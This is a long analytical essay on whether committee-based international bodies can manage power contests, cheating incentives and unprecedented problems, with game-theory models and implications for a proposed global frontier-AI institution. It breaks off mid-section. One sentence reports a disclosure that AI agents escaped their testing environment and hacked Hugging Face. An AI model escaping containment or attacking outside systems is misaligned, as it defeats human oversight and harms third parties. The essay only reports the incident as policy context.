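# Can committee-based international bodies handle rivalry, cheating and unprecedented problems? The evidence, and what it means for a global AI body

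## What the question asks and how it can be tested

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked the member states of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under the text of the appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China, the world leaders in AI, had signed at launch, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The appeal is not binding. It creates no agency and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

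Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, one of the two initiators of a proposed international body to oversee AI development, likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The agency is an intergovernmental body, meaning that representatives of member governments take the main decisions. Most such bodies are also committee-based, which means they decide through a meeting of state delegates rather than through an executive, a court or a single lead state. Critics hold that committee-based bodies do badly when states compete for power, when each state gains by cheating, and when the problem is unprecedented. If the critics are right, a global AI body of the usual kind might be a poor use of scarce diplomatic effort. Whether they are right depends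 a good deal on what counts as doing badly and on what would have happened without the committee.

### How a committee of states reaches a decision

The United Nations General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, is the most familiar example. According to *Action Phase*, a UN guide to the Assembly's procedure, only a member state or the Assembly's president can formally submit a draft resolution, and the draft must fall under an item already on the agenda. The state that writes the draft is its sponsor, and only the sponsor and its co-sponsors can change the wording until the Assembly takes it up. Many drafts repeat an earlier resolution with a few changes. This saves a lot of work in ordinary years, but a sponsor facing a new problem has no earlier text to copy.

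The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, then formats the draft, translates it into six languages and circulates it. This takes at least three days, and delegates should normally have the text the day before they act on it. If the resolution costs money, the Secretary-General must estimate how much, and the Assembly's budget committee must have a chance to comment. The last stage is shorter in the fifteen-member Security Council, where Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024) puts the usual gap between a final draft and the formal meeting at under 24 hours. So when an international committee takes years over something, the reason is usually the difficulty of finding a text that enough governments can accept, rather than the paperwork.

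Delegates have limited freedom to negotiate. Ministries at home instruct them on what to seek, what they may concede and what they must refuse, and they must get new instructions before accepting an offer outside those limits. Treib's *Government Positions in Negotiations beyond the Nation State* models how governments form these positions as a weighing of costs and benefits for important domestic groups. But delegates also have their own incentives. Baturo and Gray's *Delegating Diplomacy* argues that permanent representatives at the United Nations face career incentives that align them with the bureaucracy and set them apart from visiting politicians. A delegate may therefore want somewhat different things from the minister at home.

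Delegates negotiate mostly over wording. The United Nations' *The Process of Negotiation* describes them as ruling out every formulation that any participant finds unacceptable, and calls what remains the "area of possible agreement". If nothing remains, diplomatic skill cannot produce a text that everyone accepts. When talks led by the Assembly's president end this way, the Assembly's standard response is to adopt a procedural decision, which sometimes asks for further consultations at a later session. A committee can therefore produce documents about a matter for years without its members agreeing on anything about it.

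The decision rule determines how many governments must agree. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines consensus this way in a footnote to its founding treaty, as Naidu (2026) explains in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a government can say it dislikes a text and still let it pass. The alternative is pooling, in which states give up their national vetoes so that a majority or weighted majority can bind all members. The UN General Assembly can vote by simple majority on most matters and by two thirds on questions such as peace and security, admission of members and the budget. It counts only votes for and against, so abstentions don't increase the number of votes needed. The Assembly's majority voting falls short of full pooling because, outside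 internal matters such as the budget, its resolutions are recommendations, and only the Security Council can adopt resolutions that legally bind states.

Governments mostly prefer consensus even where they could vote. According to the United Nations, many consider it inappropriate for sovereign states to outvote one another, some want to avoid recriminations over how they voted, and some powerful countries dislike a procedure that gives them no more weight than the smallest member. A government can also join a consensus on a text that it could never openly vote for. But a single formal objection blocks the decision, and many delegations use that power to extract concessions. Naidu shows that at the WTO an amendment to the consensus rule takes effect only when all members have accepted it, so any one of them can keep the rule in place indefinitely.

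After a body adopts a text, somebody has to carry it out. Usually national governments do this by passing laws, spending money or giving up something they were doing. Members can also choose delegation, giving an international secretariat, inspectorate or court authority to act without a fresh vote. Delegation is attractive for two tasks, verification and enforcement. Verification is checking, by inspection or technical means, whether a party keeps its commitments. Enforcement is penalizing a party that breaks them, or withholding benefits from it. A body may have a good deal of verification and very little enforcement. Any violation it detects then goes back to the same committee of delegates, which uses the same decision rule and often includes the violator or its allies.

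### Three kinds of problem

A *power contest* is a problem in which one state's gain in relative strength is another's loss. Two colleagues competing for a single promotion are in a similar position, as are two rival navies arguing over how many warships each may keep. Most power contests leave some room for a deal, since both navies would like to spend less on ships and neither wants a war by accident. In a fully zero-sum contest, any agreement that benefits one side makes the other worse off, so no institution can help, whatever its design. The dispute about committees therefore matters only for contests that leave some room for a deal.

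In an *incentive problem*, everyone gains from joint restraint, but each party gains more by defecting while the others hold back. Suppose ten households share a well in a drought. Watering a garden gives its owner a benefit of 3 but lowers the water, which harms each of the ten households, including the owner, by 1. Each owner therefore gains 2 by watering, whatever the neighbours do. If all ten water, each ends up 7 worse off (3 minus 10) than if none had. National fleets fishing on the high seas face the same problem. Unlike rivals in a power contest, the households don't want to be stronger than one another. Each would happily stop watering if it could be sure the others would too, so a reliable way of checking on them would solve much of the problem.

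An *unprecedented problem* is one for which no agreed rule, procedure or past case exists when the decision is needed. Delegates must therefore first agree on what sort of thing they are dealing with. A residents' association faces such a problem when the owner of the building's first electric car wants to charge it from the shared supply and the bylaws don't cover this. Governments faced one in October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and no treaty settled whether a satellite passing over a country violated its airspace. A new strain of influenza doesn't meet the definition, because health authorities have rules for reporting it and past outbreaks to reason from.

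Advanced AI may combine rivalry, incentives to cheat and unprecedented problems. If the most capable models bring military and economic advantage, any state that pulls ahead does so at its rivals' expense. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, describes Washington, Brussels and Beijing as openly pursuing competing visions of how to govern the technology. Every state might be safer if all developers tested thoroughly before release, yet each gains by releasing first while the others are still testing. Some events also have little precedent. The Straits Times recounts OpenAI's disclosure that in July 2026 its AI agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Stokel-Walker reports that a 40-member United Nations scientific panel warned in the same month that policymakers may not get the evidence they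 need until it is too late to act. The seriousness of each problem is open to dispute, and someone who expects AI to be an ordinary commercial technology will see a modest incentive to cheat and little else. The problems could also be harder to handle together than separately, because inspections that would reassure states that nobody is cheating may show a rival what it needs to catch up.

### Deciding, complying and solving

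In July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a Geneva audience that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker). Yet the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* reports that roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. Both can be true, because agreeing to a recommendation commits a state to little, many recommendations repeat last year's, and the drafters may already have removed anything a determined government would have objected to.

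The first measure of performance is whether the body makes decisions. Decisions are the easiest result to count, and a body can achieve little without them, but counting resolutions gives a repeated platitude the same weight as a demanding commitment.

Whether members comply is a separate question. The United Nations defends consensus by arguing that, because the General Assembly cannot bind states, they are more likely to implement a resolution they have all accepted than one they did not vote for. This argument is reasonable, and it means that a rule that slows decisions might still improve their implementation. But high compliance can mislead, because a treaty that requires only what its members were already doing will have perfect compliance and change nothing. A useful test compares what members do under a commitment with what they would have done without it.

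The last test is whether the problem shrinks. A fisheries body can decide promptly and its members can all comply, yet the fish can still disappear because the agreed quota was too high or because boats from non-member states took the rest. Problems also sometimes fade for reasons unrelated to the institution, so outcomes alone don't measure its effect. For example, two United Nations agencies set up the Broadband Commission in 2010 to widen internet access through advocacy, with no power to bind states. Stokel-Walker observes that after 15 years a quarter of the world's population remains disconnected, and reads this as a sign of the limits of voluntary initiatives. That may be right, but establishing it would also require an estimate of how many people would be offline today if the commission had never existed.

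### Compared with what

The weak version of the critics' claim is that committees do worse on power contests, incentive problems and unprecedented problems than on easier business such as postal rates. This is very likely true, but it is almost no help to a government deciding what to do. Hospitals have higher death rates than hotels because their patients are sick, which is no reason to keep sick people out of hospital. The strong version is that committees do worse on these problems than some other available arrangement would have done. Only the strong version supports choosing a different arrangement, and testing it requires specifying which one.

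One option for frontier AI is a deal between the two leading powers. The Straits Times reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet three days after the September appeal came out, with AI expected on the agenda. Two governments can agree on wording much faster than 193 can. But the power contest is sharpest between these two, so negotiating without the others would not make that rivalry easier to resolve, and everyone else would live with a result they had no part in shaping. Another option is a club, a small group of states that agrees first and may admit others later. The 22 signatories, whose statement remains open for further endorsements, look a little like the beginning of one. A club can choose members who already think alike, but it cannot bind the states outside it, which here include the two most important ones.

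Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, favours unilateral action. He objected to the appeal because negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years while the companies carry on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the American government could hold leading developers to account now by enforcing existing European legislation and anti-hacking laws. A major advantage of this approach is that it needs nobody else's consent. But it does nothing about developers beyond the reach of both jurisdictions, and each government would still have to accept the disadvantages of restraining its own firms while rivals hold back less.

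There may also be no agreement at all. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, considers genuinely binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. According to Stokel-Walker, he thinks this leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live. This may well be the realistic alternative to any given proposal, in which case even a slow and shallow committee could be an improvement, as long as it does not make governments complacent about pursuing something better.

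These options can be combined. Two powers can settle the core of a text and bring it to a larger body, and a government can enforce its own law while it negotiates. When the options do compete, they compete for time. If a committee needs five years to produce a text, that result should be compared with everything a club or a two-power deal could have achieved in that time, including the chance that it would have achieved nothing.

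### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can run the same crisis twice, once with a committee and once without, so the comparison relies on several imperfect kinds of evidence. One is formal theory, which models states as players with stated aims and works out what follows. It is most useful for rebutting claims that agreement is impossible. If self-interested rivals in a model keep an agreement, then rivalry and self-interest alone do not rule agreement out. But the mathematics cannot show whether real governments are as patient or as well informed as the model requires.

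Laboratory experiments allow more control than historical cases do. A researcher can randomly assign groups to decide by majority vote or by unanimity, then attribute a difference in results to the rule. However, the participants are usually private individuals playing for small sums over an hour or two, with no government to consult and no military power. Policy exercises, in which officials or experts act out a crisis, are closer to real diplomacy but lack most of this control. They can reveal a mistake that nobody had thought of, but a few runs cannot show how often governments would make it.

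Statistical studies cover many organisations or treaties over decades, which reduces the risk of generalising from one famous disaster. Their weakness is that states choose their own institutions. Governments that already trust each other may be more willing to accept majority voting, so if their organisation decides quickly, the cause may be that trust rather than the voting rule. Researchers can adjust for some of this. They also tend to measure decisions, which are easier to count than wars that were avoided.

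Historical cases have real stakes, and good archives can show who blocked what, when and on whose instructions. But the cases are few and differ in many ways, and what a different institution would have done is a matter of judgement. The record is also skewed towards failures, because spectacular breakdowns attract historians and a dispute that a technical committee quietly resolved may leave little more than minutes.

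The record of AI diplomacy is short, but it deserves more attention than its length suggests because it is the only evidence that concerns AI directly. It can show something about which governments will endorse which statements, but much less about whether they would keep a promise that required sacrifices, because texts like the September appeal contain no obligation that a state could break.

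## Theory: when rival states can keep an agreement

No authority above states can stop a government from breaking an agreement it has signed. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) points out that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. An agreement between rivals lasts only as long as each does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing, and they have worked out fairly precisely what it requires.

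The households sharing a well in the previous section chose only once. Governments usually face the same incentive problem every year. This changes the answer, because a state that cheats one year faces other states' response in later years.

### Retaliation, patience and detection

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of an incentive problem. Suppose two states have agreed to some form of restraint, and in each period each state either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3.

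Now let the game continue with no fixed end, and suppose each state cooperates until it sees the other cheat, after which it cheats forever. Let w be the weight a state puts on the next period, so that a payoff one period away counts for w times as much as the same payoff today. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

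w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later period. At w = 0.5, the gain equals the total later loss, discounted by w. If a period is a year, this threshold is easy to meet, because a government that valued next year at half of this year would have little reason to build a bridge. But w also falls when leaders doubt that the relationship will continue, so an unstable government may fall below 0.5 even if its leaders are patient.

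The threat of retaliation works only if the other side notices the cheating. If detection takes four periods, the cheating state gets the payoff of 5 four times before retaliation starts. The condition becomes w⁴ ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least 0.84. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives the same kind of condition in continuous time. With the payoffs above, its formula implies that states with a discount rate of 10% a year could keep the agreement even if cheating stayed hidden for 6.9 years. Verification therefore doesn't have to be fast, as long as the stakes are moderate and delayed retaliation still hurts.

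The model shows only that cooperation is possible. If each state expects the other to cheat, cheating is its best reply, and both can keep cheating forever, however patient they are. An agreement enforced by permanent retaliation is also fragile when monitoring is unreliable. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period, the required weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, but the agreement collapses by accident after 20 periods on average. Milder punishments would do less damage after a false alarm, but they would also deter less cheating.

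### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each state has been assumed to care only about its own payoff. Realists, who think that the lack of a world government forces states to compete for security, object that rivals don't behave like this. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state also has to consider who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy. He was replying to liberal institutionalists, who had used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that institutions can help states cooperate.

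This objection is easy to add to the model. Let each state value its own payoff minus r times its rival's. At r = 0 it ignores the rival, and at r = 1 the contest is fully zero-sum. Mutual cooperation is now worth 3 − 3r and mutual cheating 1 − r. Cheating alone is still worth 5, since the victim gets nothing. The condition becomes

w ≥ (2 + 3r)/(4 + r).

| Weight on the rival's payoff (r) | Minimum w, detection after 1 period | Minimum w, detection after 4 periods | Longest tolerable detection time at a 10% annual discount rate |
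|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 6.9 years |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2.5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.1 years |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 5 months |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | none |

Cooperation fails completely only at r = 1, where mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are both worth zero. Below that, rivals can sometimes keep an agreement. But the last column supports much of the realists' case, because two intense rivals might need to catch cheating within months, while two indifferent states could wait years.

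The equal split of 3 and 3 also makes a deal look easier to reach than it would be with unequal gains. Suppose cooperation gives one state 4 and the other 2. Both still do better than the 1 they would get without it. But the second state now values the deal at 2 − 4r and mutual cheating at 1 − r, so it refuses whenever r is above one third. If the first state makes a side payment of 1, the split is equal again and the second state no longer has this reason to refuse.

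In 1991, the political scientist Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that they matter less as the number of states grows. As a simplified example, suppose each of five states values its own payoff minus the average of the other four, which is as competitive as the model allows. Two of them can make a deal that puts both ahead of the other three. Each partner subtracts only a quarter of the other's gain, so the required weight falls from 1 to 0.65.

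That result supports the case for clubs more than the case for a universal body. If all five states sign and gain equally, none gains relative to the others, so states this competitive would see no point in signing. The dilution also depends on states comparing themselves with everyone. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, even many realists think that states care most about relative gains when facing a powerful, antagonistic rival. If two great powers mostly watch each other, adding another 191 members does little to reduce their concern. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes Snidal's result more directly, arguing that it rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions, one of them about what a relative gain is.

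Robert Powell, the third main participant, asked why states would care about relative gains. He argued that they need not care about them for their own sake. A rival's gain is dangerous mainly when the rival could use it to attack at an acceptable cost. On this view, r depends on the situation, including the military technology, rather than on the character of states.

Fearon builds on this by arguing that relative gains can block a deal only if a state fears that its partner will later use the extra strength against it, and the two cannot divide the gains in a way that keeps their relative strength the same. He finds little evidence of such fears in the trade cases that realists had relied on, including Grieco's own case of talks between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff barriers. Governments bargained hard for advantage there, but mostly because they wanted more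 money. This evidence is fairly convincing for trade between allies, but much weaker for adversaries negotiating over something with military uses.

Some apparent concern for relative gains is really disagreement over who gets what. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India. The agreement reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after 1962, so India got less than it wanted, even if goodwill followed. Whenever states divide a disputed good, at least one of them gets less than it wanted, and they have to agree on a division before there is anything to enforce.

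### Why a long future makes for hard bargaining

The prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, but a real treaty could take many forms, and its parties rank them differently. Fearon therefore splits the problem into two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals, one better for each state. Either can hold out, hoping the other will concede, but both suffer from having no agreement while they wait. In the second phase, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose.

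A long future makes the second phase easier, as the calculations above showed. In the first phase it has the opposite effect. If an agreement will last for decades, winning the better terms is worth decades of extra benefit, and a patient state hardly minds another year of waiting. In the version where both sides know each other's costs, the average wait when the dispute is not settled at once is

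(x − y) / (d × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the gap between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are each side's costs per year without agreement, and d is the discount rate. The wait grows without limit as d approaches zero. In Fearon's example, the better deal is 20% better than the worse one and the discount rate is 10%, which gives an average wait of one year in the least efficient equilibrium. At a discount rate of 5% the wait would be two years, and at 1% it would be ten.

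If neither side knows how much delay hurts the other, each can hold out to signal that delay doesn't hurt it much. The side that delay hurts less holds out longer and tends to get its way. In Fearon's example of this kind, the average delay is about 11 years at a discount rate of 10%.

Trade talks roughly fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when the US government's negotiating authority was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, they let three such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that the parties expected the result to bind them, which made better terms worth holding out for. By the same logic, a proposed body may be harder to create if states expect it to be strong.

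The model has each state wait for the other to surrender, whereas real states can usually propose compromises. When both sides know each other's costs, models that allow continuous offers typically predict immediate agreement. With uncertainty, they can predict either immediate agreement or delay. In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the rest going ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain while negotiating the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on the European Community's internal market. The threat is weak against a state that the agreement needs, and an agreement on frontier AI would need at least the United States and China.

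Fearon also uses the model to warn about a bias in the evidence. When governments expect that nobody could enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may sign something vague, discuss how to improve monitoring, or not negotiate at all. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find few governments worrying about cheating, because that worry keeps serious negotiations from starting.

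### Power shifts and leads that last

In the repeated game, the two states stay equally able to hurt each other. If one is growing stronger instead, an agreement can fail even when both sides know all the facts and would prefer peace. The standard account, from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that the rising state cannot credibly commit to remaining generous once it has become dominant.

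Suppose two states divide a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, the winner takes the prize in every remaining year and each side loses 10. One state is declining, so its probability of winning a war is 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it. If it waits, the rising state will offer it no more next year than it could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. So even if the rising state gives up the whole 100 this year, the declining state gets only 110 by waiting, and it attacks.

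Both states would have preferred splitting the total 70 to 30 each year to fighting a war. The declining state would get 140 instead of the 130 it could expect from war, and the rising state would get 60 instead of 50. The deal fails because next year the rising state could take 90 and would have no reason to settle for 30. Peace would have been possible if power had shifted more slowly. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting could be worth up to 140 to it, more than the 130 from war. Powell generalised this argument in 2006, showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far and fast compared with what the parties would save by not fighting.

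A similar difficulty arises when cheating itself shifts power. In the repeated game, retaliation pushed a cheating state down to 1 per period. Suppose instead that cheating brings a lasting lead, which gives the state L in every later period whatever its victim does. If L is 2, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If L is 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough, since the state can expect at least as much after cheating as it got from cooperating. When L is above 3, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state values the lasting lead more.

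Fearon makes the same point about relative gains in general, noting that future retaliation may be useless if today's actions have changed who can hurt whom. In a civil war, for example, a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state may be able to eliminate the opponents who would have retaliated.

In a separate model of arming, Fearon lets two states build weapons one unit at a time, and an attacker eliminates its opponent if its lead in arms reaches a set percentage. States that are patient enough, and that want each other's territory enough, build until neither could win by adding one more unit. If the required lead is 50%, each state stops at three units, and if it is 10%, each stops at eleven. In this model, patience leads to more weapons, the reverse of its effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

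Technologies that favour the attacker may not always damage cooperation. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack, where arms also influence how they settle other disputes. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends this model and argues that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. Such technologies may still damage cooperation in most cases, but this doesn't follow from the logic alone.

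### Many members or deep commitments

Retaliation usually hurts the states that carry it out, and the problem grows with the number of members. In the example of the ten households at the well, watering a garden brings its owner 3 and takes 1 from every household. If one household breaks an agreement to abstain, the other nine could respond by watering for a round while the offender abstains to make amends. Each of the nine would gain 3 from its garden and lose 9 because nine gardens are drawing down the well, so it would end up 6 worse off than if all ten had abstained. All nine would rather forgive the offender, and the offender can work this out in advance.

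With only four households, the threat is credible. The three that retaliate each gain 3 and lose 3, so they lose nothing by carrying it out. In general, the threat is credible when the number of members is at most 1 plus the ratio of the garden's benefit (3) to the harm it does each household (1).

The economist Scott Barrett formalizes this kind of argument in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, also for a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty. Depending on the problem, the limit can be lower than three or at least 200. But about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. In the well example, ten households could keep a ban if a watered garden were worth 9 to its owner instead of 3, but the ban would then leave each household only 1 better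 off than if they all watered, compared with 7 in the original case.

A small group can go ahead without the others, but outsiders gain more than members do. If four of the original ten households form a club and the other six keep watering, each member ends up 1 better off than in the free-for-all, and each outsider ends up 4 better off without changing anything. So the club is worth having, but joining it isn't attractive to the other six.

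The other way to keep every state in is to require less of each one. In the two-state game, a shallower agreement might pay each side 2 when both comply and pay 2.5 to a state that cheats alone, with mutual cheating still worth 1. The weight a state must give the future then falls from 0.5 to 0.33, so less patient states can keep the agreement, but they gain only half as much from it as from the deeper one. Fearon reports that George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states generally choose agreements only as deep as they expect they can enforce.

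A treaty can loosen Barrett's limit by specifying who retaliates. Suppose the ten households assign retaliation to just three of them. Each of the three breaks even, and the offender loses 3 in the round when it makes amends, which is enough to deter cheating if w is at least 0.67. But the six bystanders also lose 3 each and would press for forgiveness. Whether they succeed depends on politics, which this calculation doesn't include. Barrett also finds that his result is the same whether states obey treaties out of habit or only because of sanctions, presumably because even a law-abiding state remains free not to join.

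### What a body can change in these models

Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, asked why states build lasting institutions if conflict is the rule. His answer, in the 1984 book *After Hegemony*, was largely that institutions provide information. They make it easier to see what other states are doing, and their rules define what counts as cheating. In the model, a body that cuts detection time from four periods to one lowers the required weight from 0.84 to 0.5, and clear definitions reduce the false alarms that end agreements by accident.

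A body can also help states divide the gains. When it handles several issues at once, a state that gets the worse half of one deal can get the better half of another, which has the same effect as the side payment that turned 4 and 2 into 3 and 3. Fearon adds that repeated negotiations in one place create precedents, which give states obvious terms to settle on, and that a visible collapse of talks embarrasses the governments responsible. The division also depends on the body's rules, including its voting rule, because they determine who can propose what and who can block it. These advantages have to outweigh the harder bargaining that a durable institution encourages, and we can't tell from theory alone whether they do.

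An international body can do little to change the stakes. Meetings and inspectors don't change how much a state would gain by being the only one to cheat, how much it fears its rival's success, or whether a lead in the technology would last. Even good information helps only if it arrives while retaliation can still be effective. If a state needs six periods of cheating to gain an irreversible lead, discovering the cheating after four gives its rival time to respond, but discovering it after eight is too late.

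## Theory: what the decision rule does to the outcome

Even when rival states could keep an agreement, their delegates must first adopt it, and under a consensus rule one objection blocks adoption. Critics of committees can argue that this becomes more likely as membership grows. If each of n members independently accepts a text with probability 0.95, all of them accept it with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.77 for 5 members, 0.46 for 15 and about 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) for 193. For an even chance that all 193 members accept a text, each would have to accept it with probability 0.996.

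A large membership is much less of an obstacle under majority rule. If each of 193 members has a 55% chance of accepting a text, it wins a simple majority about 92% of the time.

About 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. Taken literally, the calculation implies that the Assembly should almost never reach consensus, so the model must be missing something.

### Why objections are rarer than the calculation implies

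Governments don't make up their minds independently. Allies consult each other, and regional groups often agree on a common position before a debate. If the 193 members formed ten blocs that decided independently, each with a 95% chance of accepting, the probability of unanimous acceptance would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

Sponsors also change their texts. If each of the 193 members accepts a first draft with probability 0.95, about ten would object. The sponsor can ask them what they dislike, then reword the passage, offer something in return or persuade them that it is harmless. If this works for nine objectors in ten, each member accepts the final text with probability 0.995. The probability that all 193 accept it is then 0.38, compared with 0.95 for ten blocs.

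A government that still dislikes the text may keep quiet, although some want their reluctance on the record. Lockwood Payton's *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010) gives the example of an Assembly vote on an International Atomic Energy Agency report. 146 states voted in favour and none against, but Cuba, Iraq, Jordan, Sudan and Yemen abstained.

How attractive silence is to a government depends on what would happen if it objected. Many bodies seek consensus but can fall back on a vote, and a government that expects to lose the vote gains little by forcing one. Lockwood Payton describes this as bargaining in "the shadow of the vote". The United Nations conference on the law of the sea deliberately made it harder to fall back on a vote. Delegates could vote on the text only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that all efforts to reach consensus had failed.

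Some governments stay silent under pressure. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) argues that in world trade talks, powerful states sometimes use leverage from outside the rules to tilt the bargaining "invisibly", so the resulting consensus can be lopsided and may even leave some members worse off. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) observes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. A poor country that depends on a larger one for aid has the same legal right to object, but may be unable to use it without risking that aid. A high rate of consensus is therefore fairly weak evidence that governments agree.

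### Five states on a line

Amending a text makes it easier to pass, but the final version may change very little. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) offers a way to work out how much change is possible. It defines a "veto player" as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo.

Suppose five states, A to E, are deciding how many times a year inspectors may visit each facility. A wants 2 visits, B 4, C 6, D 8 and E 10, and each state prefers numbers closer to its own. The table shows which numbers could replace the existing rule.

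| States that must agree | If there are now no visits | If there are now 3 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 to 11 | 4 to 8 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 to 7 | 4 only |
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 3 | no change |

When there are no inspections, even a unanimity rule permits some progress, because all five states prefer 3 visits to none. A, the least enthusiastic state, sets the upper limit. Once they have settled on 3, A vetoes any increase, even though the other four want more, and those four veto any decrease.

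B, C and D could give up their vetoes without changing the result in either column. In Tsebelis's terms, the two extreme states "absorb" them. If another 188 states joined and all wanted between 2 and 10 visits, unanimity would still permit exactly the same changes. On a single issue, the distance between the most opposed members matters more than the number of members. The number matters more when a text covers several issues, because a state with moderate views on inspections may have an extreme view on who should pay for them, and its veto can then affect the result.

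This is discouraging for a power contest, because the rivals are likely to be the extreme states, and a smaller body that includes both is just as stuck. Excluding A would let the other four raise the number of visits from 3 to 4, but A would then be outside the agreement.

Tsebelis's main international example is the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987. European Community governments had normally decided by unanimity, and the Act introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires more than half of the votes but not all of them. Within five years the Community had passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed its single market. The new voting rule probably helped, but the same governments had just committed themselves to a single market, so they would presumably have passed some of this legislation anyway.

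Tsebelis also points out that policy stability is good or bad depending on whether one likes the existing policy. If the five states already have a sensible rule of 3 visits, unanimity stops a temporary majority from abolishing it. This protection is useful in an incentive problem, where the value of an agreement depends on states expecting it to last. It is much less useful in an unprecedented problem, where the existing policy is usually to do nothing.

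### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on. Requiring more members to agree reduces the harm each member expects from decisions taken against its will, to zero under unanimity, but agreement then takes more time and effort to reach. In their account, the best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort.

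Suppose a body has ten members, and k of them must agree. Let the expected harm to each member be 10 − k and the burden of bargaining be k²/12. The best rule is k = 6, where the sum is lowest at 4 + 3 = 7. If decisions could do three times as much harm, the expected harm would be 3 × (10 − k) and the best rule would be unanimity, with a sum of 8.3 compared with 15 at k = 6.

This formula understates how hard bargaining becomes as the rule approaches unanimity. When seven of ten members must agree, the others can leave out one that demands too much, but when all ten must agree, nobody is replaceable, so each can try to claim most of the benefit for itself. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect bargaining to become dramatically harder close to unanimity, and think agreement would be almost impossible in a large group. The calculation at the start of this section also leaves this out, because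 it treats every refusal as sincere, when a state that likes a text may still refuse it to win concessions.

Even so, they conclude that a member facing severe harm may rationally insist on near-unanimity, and prefer no collective decision to a weaker safeguard. Their example is local zoning, where changing the permitted use of one property may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. Governments have much more at stake when they decide about their armed forces.

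The theory also fits states less well because it assumes that members don't know who will be on the losing side, whereas governments often have a fairly good idea. Lockwood Payton argues that states that expect to be in the voting minority will favour consensus, whether or not they are major powers. So when governments argue over the voting rule, they may really be arguing over the decisions they expect it to produce.

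### The joint-decision trap

Unanimity can become more of a problem as an organisation ages. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained why in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). The trap arises when a central body's decisions depend directly on the agreement of member governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so.

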